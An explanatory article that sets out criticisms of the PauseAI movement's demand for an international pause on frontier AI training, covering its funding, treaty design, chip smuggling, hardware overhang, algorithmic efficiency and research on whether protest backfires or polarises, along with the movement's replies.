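# Criticism of PauseAI's tactics and messaging, and the movement's replies

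## What PauseAI asks for, how it campaigns and who objects

PauseAI is a grassroots movement that campaigns for an international pause on the development of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Joep Meindertsma founded it in May 2023. Its volunteers protest outside the offices of AI companies, write to politicians and try to persuade the public that advanced AI could end in disaster. Some critics think that fear is absurd, while others share it but object to the proposed pause, the campaigning or the organisation itself.

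Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the models behind the leading chatbots. It excludes narrow tools like software that looks for cancer in medical images. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and many proposals for regulation use it to set their limits. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

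The last term, p(doom), is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Estimates vary widely. PauseAI's *FAQ* gives a range of 2% to 97% for AI safety researchers, with an average of 30%, and a mean of about 14% (median 5%) for AI researchers in general. PauseAI warns that both groups are self-selected, in opposite directions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at "between 10-90%" in *We're not ready* (2023), a range so wide that it shows little more than that he is worried. Even so, such estimates motivate some people to act. In September 2026 campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher warned of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

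### The organisation and its money

Meindertsma began with a server on Discord, an online chat service. The early protests were tiny. Joseph Miller, now director of the British chapter, PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the chapter's first protest had two participants, including him. By September 2025 PauseAI counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and had just won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In February 2026 more than 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI UK organised with other groups, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026). A rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000, Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

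PauseAI's current structure dates from December 2025. Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Maxime Fournes, chief executive of the federation, describe it in a mid-2026 forum post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Before the change, a leadership team of around twenty people set the direction, and a different subset attended each meeting. Now a small paid team runs the organisation under Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years, unpaid, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma sits on the board. The federation has more than fifteen national groups, which must adopt the same values, public positions and code of conduct but otherwise run their own affairs. If a chapter departs from these, the global team can revoke its licence to use the name.

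PauseAI US is a separate organisation rather than one of these chapters. Holly Elmore founded and leads it, it has its own staff and budget, and da Rui and Fournes say at the top of their post that they are not writing about it. A complaint about Elmore's organisation does not necessarily apply to Fournes's, which is often called PauseAI Global to avoid confusion between the two.

PauseAI's leaders say it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, which is very little for an organisation active on several continents. In mid-2026 its money was running out, and Da Rui and Fournes wrote that it would last until October. They said PauseAI needed $300,000 a year just to survive, and asked for about $1 million to fill out the team and start chapters in Asia. The British chapter, which cost about £100,000 a year, was in a worse position. Miller told prospective donors that the global body had paid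 for everything but could do so only until the end of June. In a separate appeal, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months of money in hand and had raised some £13,000 in two months.

PauseAI stayed open past its October deadline. In the weeks before, Foot reported, tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of extinction. In November the French chapter, Pause IA, called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one, as Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, and the rally of 1,000 followed a week later. It is less clear what money kept the movement going. Rallies are cheap and volunteers are unpaid, so a large crowd is poor evidence that it was well funded.

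### The demand

The current version of PauseAI's proposal, dated 9 October 2024, calls for a halt to training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" until developers know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Companies have since sold several generations of stronger models, so the proposed limit is now well below the capability of products in ordinary use.

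The public statement that supporters sign is less dated because it names no model. It calls for an international treaty to pause the training of "the most powerful general AI systems". In September 2025 PauseAI deleted the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers took it to mean that researchers would soon solve the safety problem. The pause has no fixed length. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI stresses that it is not repeating the Future of Life Institute's call for "at least 6 months". Training would resume once there was broad agreement that developers could do it safely, and the pause would be permanent if the problem turned out to have no solution.

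The treaty would need the signature of every member state of the United Nations. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve or refuse large training runs and vet finished models before their release. PauseAI would also ban training on copyrighted material and hold developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models, though these two proposals get less attention. It lists both among measures that would slow the industry down. Someone could accept PauseAI's argument about extinction and still reject either of them.

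PauseAI pursues these aims through protest, lobbying and informing the public, according to its *Theory of Change*. Protests win attention and recruits, and even small ones get good press coverage because the subject is fairly new. PauseAI treats every volunteer as a potential amateur lobbyist who can write to politicians, meet them and stay in touch. Its newest tool, Activoice, lets a citizen send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. PauseAI informs the public through articles, videos, talks and debates.

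### Why PauseAI thinks a movement is necessary

Da Rui and Fournes build their theory of change around a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent expert briefing on catastrophic risks from AI, more or less believes it, and then does nothing. To act, the politician would have to spend political capital and take on an industry that the government at home is courting, and no voter has asked for any of this. In their view, a better briefing would not change the politician's mind about acting, but six months of letters from constituents might.

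They say they met this politician at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position but asked for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares such politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients after losing money in a year when everybody does, but not after losing money alone. By this reasoning, politicians who privately worry about AI have a reason to stay with the majority, and a visible movement shows them that they would not be alone.

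This also explains why PauseAI is relaxed about clumsy letters. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On that view an email counts because somebody took the trouble to send it, and experts can supply the argument. (Whether an email that takes under a minute shows much commitment is another matter.)

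One conversation with an MEP is weak evidence. The mechanism is plausible, but da Rui and Fournes themselves note that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without any strong constituency behind it, which counts against a general rule. They reply that companies and states have far stronger incentives to continue with AI than they had with cloning, which seems right. This suggests that a mass movement would be useful for an AI treaty, but it doesn't show that governments would never act without one.

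Public pressure is only part of what da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires. They give five conditions:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers that staying outside the treaty becomes unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
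5. the capacity to turn a sudden event, such as an accident or a scandal, into political action before the moment passes.

PauseAI works on the public mandate, political will in major powers and readiness for sudden events. It leaves elite agreement and policy drafting mostly to scientists and to groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the case for funding PauseAI early rests on readiness, because an organisation cannot recruit and train its organisers in the week that public concern surges. The plan looks weakest on political will in the major powers. The leading developers are in the United States and China, but Elmore's separate organisation runs the American campaign, and Da Rui and Fournes concede that they have no organised presence in Asia yet. They hope that pressure in many other countries will produce governments willing to convene the talks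 and press the two powers to join.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one demand that an ordinary supporter can state and defend. They call the pause an instrument and say that they would back a better one if it appeared. PauseAI UK adds that having the demand in the name prevents anyone from quietly weakening it. It is reasonable to want both a fixed demand and the freedom to change it, but the two aims conflict, since an organisation called PauseAI would find it awkward to announce that it had found something better than a pause.

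### Who objects

The critics want different things, and an answer that satisfies one of them may be worthless to another.

Some critics want advanced AI sooner. They expect it to cure diseases and make people richer, so they see every year of delay as a loss, and a well-designed, effective treaty would be worse for them than one with loopholes. PauseAI says in its FAQ that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that it wants to stop only the largest general systems. That may soften the disagreement but cannot remove it, because these critics are waiting for exactly those systems.

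A second camp of safety researchers takes the danger seriously but prefers other policies. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause could make matters worse, partly because researchers need to study advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Others would prefer a short pause to an indefinite one, or a rule that stops a company only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. Karnofsky compares a pause with that kind of conditional rule in his essay.

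Political strategists worry more about the movement than about the policy. They fear that protest will make AI safety a partisan cause, that protesters will become hostile to technology in general, or that companies and politicians with other aims will exploit the support campaigners have built. The London march of February 2026 illustrates these fears. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes told the marchers that "we do not agree on everything" and listed their concerns, from safety and labour to art and human dignity. Fournes saw this variety as the event's strength, but a strategist might wonder which of those concerns the public or a minister would remember.

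Finally, some people support a pause but keep their distance from PauseAI. Several of them replied to da Rui and Fournes's post. One thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China. Another refused to fund either PauseAI or PauseAI US because of the public conduct of the latter's leader. These people already accept the argument for a treaty, so repeating it will not win them over.

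### Where PauseAI answers

PauseAI's replies lie scattered over several documents, and their ages differ a good deal.

- The proposal, in its version of 9 October 2024, sets out what PauseAI is defending.
- *Pausing AI development might go wrong* is the main answer to the charge that a pause would do harm. It has no date. PauseAI quotes Belrose in it and still uses GPT-4 as its yardstick.
- The FAQ, also undated, covers China, the reasons for protesting and the suspicion that AI companies promote talk of extinction for their own ends. Most of the events in it date from 2023.
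- PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, undated, offers very short replies, and mostly refers the reader elsewhere. To the objection that a pause will never happen, PauseAI responds that predicting the future seems harder than getting a pause, which is a retort more than an argument.
- PauseAI's *Core Positions* lists ten claims that every chapter must adopt. PauseAI derived them from a longer document of 1 September 2025.
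- Da Rui and Fournes's post, from mid-2026, takes on the objections to building a mass movement. It includes a table of ways in which the movement could fail, among them capture, a reputation for hating technology and an association with violence, with a warning sign and a countermeasure for each.

The most recent of these replies, by Da Rui and Fournes, is about the movement, and they say they devote little space to the merits of a pause. PauseAI's fullest answer to whether a pause would make the world safer is therefore still the one it wrote with GPT-4 in mind.

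## Theoretical arguments: would a pause help less careful developers or store up computing power?

PauseAI lists thirteen ways a pause could go wrong and admits that a badly designed pause might be worse than none. It and its critics disagree about whether its remedies would work.

### Rivals and secret projects

If the United States stopped training frontier AI and China did not, the first dangerous system might come from whoever cared least about the danger. PauseAI describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stop. A long pause could also give less worried companies time to catch up with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were founded by people who worried about AI risk. And a ban could drive development underground.

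PauseAI proposes binding countries with a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It thinks careless companies would gain little by catching up, because training would resume when developers could prove it safe, not on a fixed date. Secret projects would be hard to hide because a large training cluster needs special buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments could also track sales of GPUs, the graphics processors developers use to train AI.

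Whether a pause would help less careful companies depends on what ends it, and PauseAI has not always given the same condition. In its federation charter of March 2026, PauseAI (2026) asks for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". Governments could adopt binding standards long before anyone knew how to build a safe superintelligence. If the standards were weak, a careless company that had used the pause to catch up could meet them and resume development.

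The answer about secret projects rests on PauseAI's claim that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain "strongly enough to prevent uncooperative states from obtaining GPUs". The claim has some merit. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to make all top-tier AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90% of modern ones. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips with older machines, but it is about three years behind and much of its output is defective.

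However, controlling who makes the chips doesn't determine where they end up. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled into China inside computers.

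So PauseAI's claim is false as it stands. Export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but they do not keep them out. How much this matters depends on how many chips get in. By PauseAI's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips at about $10,000 each, or $250 million of hardware, and smuggling that much is harder than smuggling a few servers. But American lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and use it remotely, which requires no smuggling.

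A treaty would offer better tools than export controls do. PauseAI lists ten ways to verify compliance, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and acknowledges that each has weaknesses. For example, developers can build underground, fake a chip's location or alter its firmware. Several of the methods, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories, need the host country's consent. Chip tracking would therefore work reasonably well for reassuring countries that have already signed, but much less well for stopping one that refuses.

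### Should one country go first?

In their treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give away a lead of only about six months over the nearest Chinese company. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt that could last decades, so they have no motive to make a unilateral pause look bad. They also think that a deal between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

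On whether China would sign a pause agreement, Da Rui and Fournes think that people overstate its determination to race. They note that leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China added loss of control to the dangers in its official safety framework in 2025. In their view, American hawks have partly created the race by talking about it. They also acknowledge a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, which counts against their view. The warnings and the framework show that Chinese officials know about the problem, but neither is close to a promise to stop.

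These arguments make a treaty look far better than a unilateral pause, and in 2026 PauseAI's leaders agreed. Da Rui and Fournes write that they demand a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". Yet PauseAI still writes in its proposal that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, or even California by itself. It adds that a global pause is needed because no country will hold back for long unless others do. One could read the two statements together as a plan in which one country starts and the rest follow, but elsewhere PauseAI gives a national pause as an example of a compromise that might be worse than nothing.

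Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has explained the wording as a moral claim. She says every actor ought to refrain from advancing dangerous capabilities whether or not the others do, although ideally everyone would stop together. Her reading does not settle what the global federation means, since she leads only the US group. It also does not answer the critics' objection, which concerns the consequences of a lone pause.

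Elmore, speaking for herself and not her organisation, thinks a lone American pause would make the world safer than no pause, because foreign developers imitate American research and would slow down without it. This is plausible, because a company that copies the leader's models and smuggles the leader's chips cannot keep up its pace once the leader stops. But the gap would still shrink, and a close race leaves each side less time for safety work when it matters most. With a lead of only six months, the United States would have little room to pause again later. PauseAI could remove much of the confusion by deleting one sentence from its proposal.

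### Stored-up computing power

A treaty that every country signed would still face the problem of hardware overhang: computing power that accumulates during a pause and that developers could use all at once when it ends. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose starts from the record of GPUs between 2006 and 2021, when the performance that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued while AI developers waited, a dollar would buy 2^(t/2.5) times as much computing after t years. That is 4 times as much after five years and 16 times after ten. (After a six-month pause it would be only 15% more.)

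Belrose fears the jump in AI capabilities that would follow a pause. Researchers normally test a model, find its flaws and apply what they learn to a slightly stronger one. If the next model is vastly stronger, they may get no chance to correct their mistakes, and she thinks such jumps account for nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that governments would manage it. Better chips would strengthen existing models during the pause by making it cheap to let them try many ideas and check their own work.

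PauseAI calls this "a serious concern" and replies that it would also pause the relevant hardware research and would not let training resume until developers knew how to build safe AI, including on the more advanced chips.

The first reply goes further than PauseAI's proposal. Belrose complained in 2023 that the main demand left out hardware. The October 2024 version of the proposal mentions limits on lithography and chip design, but only among long-term policies that "we should consider". A freeze on chip research would also be much harder to get through a parliament than a freeze on large training runs, because chip companies also sell to gamers, scientists and phone makers.

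The second reply would solve the problem if the pause ended as planned, but the main disagreement is over whether it would. David Manheim, replying to Belrose's essay, said she was attacking a straw man because nobody was proposing to pause for a while and then drop all limits; a pause was meant to lead to lasting international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not ensure that it will lead to a treaty. She expects countries outside the pause to catch up until political pressure forces the others to give in. Even Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty, which is far more detailed than PauseAI's, might fail. If it failed in its tenth year, developers would have chips 16 times better and perhaps no proof of safety.

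In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts reports that it searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and hardly moved until 1963, when someone built a jet-powered car. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, so the record rose sharply for two years, though it did not quite return to its old trend.

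AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people leave during one. A ban also shrinks the market for the technology's inputs. Racing cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so engines improved without them, but AI is a major source of demand for GPUs, and chip companies would probably invest less if AI stopped growing. But a commenter on AI Impacts argued that AI may be unusual because computing power is its main bottleneck and will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. The doubling time that Belrose uses also comes largely from years when games mattered more to GPU makers than AI did, which suggests that chips can improve quite fast without frontier AI.

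The search is a good reason not to treat an overhang as the default outcome, but it is weaker evidence that one could not happen. AI Impacts still regards an overhang as "bad and plausible".

### Better algorithms

More efficient training is a larger part of the problem than chips. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing power, which could make a limit on computing power ineffective even if hardware stopped improving.

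A general model counts as more powerful than GPT-4, and so falls under PauseAI's proposed ban, if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or has abilities that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier work had found. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a training run of 10^25 operations with about 2.8 × 10^23 (10^25 ÷ 36). Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. The table compares the two rates with Belrose's figure for chips.

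| Length of pause | Computing per dollar | Operations to match a 10^25 run, at 3× a year | The same, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.7× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 5 years | 4× | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 10 years | 16× | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^17 |

The bottom row is arithmetic, not a forecast. But after only two years, with chips 1.7 times better and a training run 36 times smaller, the hardware needed falls from $250 million to about $4 million. This also undermines PauseAI's claim that private groups would probably need at least a decade after the big companies to train a dangerous general AI in secret, which might be true if algorithms stopped improving.

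A pause would probably slow these gains. Both estimates cover years in which companies spent enormous sums competing with each other, and researchers can't know whether a new method works on large models until they test it on them. Without large training runs, or much prospect of selling the results, fewer people would look for such methods. But a great deal of research uses small models, which PauseAI would leave alone, and a single idea can improve efficiency as much as years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

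PauseAI's third condition is meant to catch small but capable models. PauseAI admits that a cap on abilities is "tricky", because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It also supports pausing the relevant algorithmic research, but concedes that this would be harder to enforce than limits on computing, since hardware is easier to trace than software. As a precedent, it suggests the law against child pornography, which bans making, sharing or possessing certain information. The comparison is weak because police can recognise a forbidden image when they find it, whereas an efficient training method may look like any other mathematics.

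Scher and colleagues propose a more serious plan. They would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside monitored buildings. They would also restrict the research itself, which they think inspectors could enforce because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. But at the sixfold rate, developers could match a run of 10^25 operations while staying under the upper limit in about 15 months, unless the research restrictions worked or governments kept lowering the limit. A treaty that covered only chips would therefore work only temporarily.

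### The wrong pause

The arguments so far concern the pause that PauseAI wants, but politicians may enact a different one. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, attacked the whole idea of a pause as "bad policy and worse politics".

Leicht expects support for a pause to come mostly from people with ordinary grievances against AI, such as lost jobs or higher electricity bills. A ban inside the United States would satisfy them, even without a treaty or limits on the models that companies use internally, which are the parts that matter for extinction. Campaigners would thus help pass a law that gives up the United States' lead and does little about the risk. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* offers some support for this. It credits Sanders with sincere concern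 about AI risk but calls the text of his bill more "scattershot" than his speeches.

In a published rebuttal, a supporter of a pause argued that Leicht implausibly assumes people worried about extinction will be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. The supporter wrote that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so these people should join and steer it. The supporter also argued that if Congress did vote for a unilateral pause, the American security establishment would fight it, and the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international pause.

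Leicht replied that this last prediction also requires the movement to have a precise amount of power, enough to overcome every other obstacle but not enough to stop officials from delaying its victory while they talked to China. He agrees that a movement is coming, but he doubts that people worried about extinction could steer it as far as a treaty, and fears that they would discredit their own cause by joining.

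Leicht is right that nobody should count on the security services to fix a bad pause. He is less persuasive on how bad the compromise would be, because Sanders's summary of the bill includes a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws, one of the things Leicht expected a popular pause to lack.

PauseAI itself recognized this danger and says it can reduce the danger "by being consistent and clear in our communications about what we want". But it has not been consistent and clear about the difference between a national and an international pause.

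Under da Rui and Fournes's post, a commenter called TsviBT passed on a worry from a private group chat that a mass movement creates political will which the industry, being better organised, then captures. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that fell under the influence of the railways it regulated. Captured AI rules might entrench the biggest developers or leave China alone in the lead. TsviBT did not think this a good enough reason to give up on campaigning. Another commenter answered that the argument would count against every attempt at regulation, and that even captured rules might slow the race. TsviBT thought that quiet diplomacy would be somewhat harder to hijack than a public movement.

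PauseAI replied that co-option is "a real threat" but that good design can prevent it. The group relies on a single demand and on organised members with some training, who are harder to win over than a crowd that shares only a grievance. The federation's rules against drift serve the same purpose. A director of PauseAI Australia said that when a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could turn them into greenwash.

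This is sensible, but it does more to protect the movement than to protect the law. The railways captured a regulator, and AI companies could do the same to the international agency that PauseAI proposes. They would need its approval for their training runs, so they would have good reason to build close ties with it, and the campaigners might have stopped paying attention by then.

### The price of waiting

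Even a pause that avoided all these failures would delay the benefits of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett made this argument in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024). If a cure for cancer arrives in fifteen years instead of five, people suffer and die in the meantime, and Barnett expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive in the same way. He would reject a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. He might campaign for a pause if it lowered the risk by 10 points, but he finds such a large reduction implausible.

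A commenter replied that the answer depends on how much one values future people. If all the generations that might ever live count equally, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any delay. Barnett thought this too extreme, because predictions about the far future are so unreliable that it is reasonable to discount it somewhat.

Barnett's two figures are very far apart even without counting future generations. With 8 billion people alive, 0.001 percentage points of extinction risk corresponds to 80,000 expected deaths, and 10 points to 800 million. About 300 million people die every five years. If earlier AI would have saved 1% of them, the delay leads to 3 million more deaths, and the pause would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.04 points to make up for them. If AI would have saved 10%, the reduction would have to be about 0.4 points. This estimate is crude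 because it ignores any benefits AI might bring besides saving lives, but it puts the break-even point well below the 10 points at which Barnett would consider joining in.

Nobody knows how many percentage points a pause would take off the risk. That depends largely on what safety researchers could achieve in the time, and Belrose expects little, because she thinks they did poor work before 2020, when they had no general models to study. PauseAI would let regulators approve some larger training runs for this reason, if someone could first assure their safety. Scher and colleagues say only that five years "might reduce risk substantially" and might not be enough. A pause also can't remove more risk than a person thinks exists. Someone who accepts the 5% that PauseAI's FAQ gives as the median among AI researchers can't expect a pause of any length to remove 10 points, though a pause that removed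 one point would still pass the crude test above.

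## Studies of protest and the movement's record: does it polarise or burn bridges?

Someone can accept the case for a pause and still think that protest is a bad way to get one. PauseAI replies in its FAQ that there is "no evidence" that protests backfire, or reduce public support for their cause, unless they are violent. That claim is wrong as stated, but PauseAI's protests are mostly not the kind that researchers have found to backfire.

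### Experiments on protest tactics

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which some participants read about moderate protests and others about extreme ones. The protesters included animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion. Protests counted as extreme if they harmed other people or were highly disruptive, which covered vandalism but also blocking a highway, a tactic few people would call violent. In all six experiments participants supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. Their earlier political views made little difference.

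A commenter under *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI member, quoted figures from an earlier version of this research. In one experiment, average support for the movement was 3.07 after a moderate protest, 2.60 after an extreme one and 2.62 after a highly extreme one. The PauseAI member replied that support for a movement differs from support for its cause, and that onlookers often dislike the tactics but approve of the aim. The distinction is fair, but it is not enough to defend the FAQ, because support for the cause usually fell too.

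PauseAI's marches look much more like the moderate protests in these experiments than the extreme ones, so the results give no reason to think that a legal march does harm. They aren't evidence that it helps either, because all three averages come from people who had read about some kind of protest, so they don't compare a march with no protest at all.

### Protests and votes

Economists have used the weather to estimate the effect of protests. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, and it should not have affected the following year's election in any other way. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in 2010. Each additional protester added well over one Republican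 vote.

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, though this estimate relies partly on rainfall data. This is good support for PauseAI's distinction between peaceful and violent protest. But nonviolent protest worked best when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, which is not happening outside Google DeepMind's offices.

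The size of these effects certainly doesn't carry over to PauseAI. The Tea Party had a major party ready to take up its demands, and both movements put far more people on the streets than PauseAI has. A march of 300 people probably changes almost no votes in either direction, but it can get into the news. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that her early protests in San Francisco were big news items despite their small size.

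European protests against genetically modified crops are a more encouraging precedent for a movement that wants to stop a technology. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Campaigners had lobbied, marched and, in some cases, torn up fields of maize, so disruptive tactics did not prevent them from winning. But they had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Mad cow disease had recently destroyed trust in food regulators, and shoppers who disliked modified food could refuse to buy it, which gave supermarkets a reason to drop it. Chatbots, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of voluntary users. The European moratorium was also only regional. American farmers kept planting the crops, and a similar outcome would defeat the purpose of an AI pause.

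### Would protest turn a pause into a partisan cause?

Critics fear that if campaigners win over politicians on one side first, voters will take their cue from those politicians, and the other side will come to oppose a pause because of who supports it. This would be especially damaging in the United States, where a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The data centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is an obvious place for such a split to begin, since both are on the left.

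The Tea Party study should worry people who hold this view, because it suggests that a protest can polarise without backfiring. The rallies it examined were legal and effective, and they worked by strengthening one party and pulling its members of Congress to the right.

Concern about AI differed little by party in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. More Republicans than Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it well, probably because a Republican was president. These figures predate the extinction warnings and rallies of autumn 2026, so they are only a baseline for judging the movement's effect. Fournes has since written that Republican voters are "in large majority anti-AI", but he gives no source, and voters who dislike AI don't necessarily want a treaty with China.

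Showing that protests caused a partisan split would require comparing opinion before and after protests, in places that had them and places that didn't. Neither PauseAI nor the critics who warn of polarisation have offered such a comparison, so the critics' warning is plausible but still a prediction.

PauseAI's answer to polarisation is to be nonpartisan. Da Rui and Fournes say they choose language and partners acceptable across the political mainstream, and present the problem as a handful of companies threatening humanity's freedom to decide its own future. Speakers from four political families addressed PauseAI's Brussels conference, which eight MEPs attended. In September 2026 Fournes urged supporters to brief conservative politicians as well, arguing that "survival is a non-partisan issue". He also suggested that Donald Trump might win a Nobel Peace Prize by negotiating a pause with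 Xi Jinping.

This is a sensible way to approach a Republican president, but a balanced panel in Brussels is weak evidence about Washington. *Explaining the Joke* offers a better reply, arguing that American politics was already dividing over AI along party lines without any help from protesters. It argues that liberals tend to treat superintelligence as hype that distracts from corporate harms, while conservatives see a race that America must win. If so, staying quiet would leave both parties to settle on positions that ignore the risk of extinction, rather than keep the issue neutral.

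### Chants, stunts and the AI companies

In Eevee's November 2024 thread on criticisms of PauseAI, Marcus Abramovitch accused the organisation of "juvenile stunts" that make AI safety advocates look less serious. He said protesters called Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic evil, and that this would not build the relationships needed to get anything done. He preferred drafting legislation, training researchers and lobbying for safety standards.

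When asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to a video of a protest. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody from PauseAI called either man evil in it. The protesters had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "reckless". Abramovitch agreed that he might have misremembered, but thought he was still "directionally correct".

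Ben West answered that "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" was a pretty tame chant. He had searched online for "protest" and found a sign accusing the University of Texas of funding genocide. He thought the sign was more extreme and less accurate than the chant. He said he could easily imagine a successful movement for a pause in which people chanted that AI development was reckless. Abramovitch replied that such protests look ridiculous to onlookers who know little about the subject and have no opinion yet.

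West is right about "reckless", which criticises what Hassabis does and is roughly what PauseAI believes. "OpenAI sucks" is harder to defend, because participants promise under PauseAI's protest code to avoid verbal aggression, offensive language and derogatory remarks. Still, Abramovitch's correction matters, because calling someone evil is very different from calling him reckless when you may later need to persuade him.

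In the same thread, Matrice Jacobine complained more broadly that PauseAI copies the climate movement without the scientific consensus that gives climate protesters their authority, so blockading an AI company would be like staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. Another participant replied that the consensus on global warming dates only from about 1990. Elmore argued that acting as if the issue matters helps bring such a consensus about. Her point has some force, but activists did not produce the temperature records behind the climate consensus. PauseAI does not blockade offices, and its protesters promise to obey the law.

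PauseAI's record with Google DeepMind is the most useful evidence on whether its tactics burn bridges. In June 2025 PauseAI held its biggest protest up to that point, outside the company's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI UK followed with an open letter to Hassabis, which 60 British policymakers signed. According to da Rui and Fournes, the *TIME* article about the letter established that DeepMind had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

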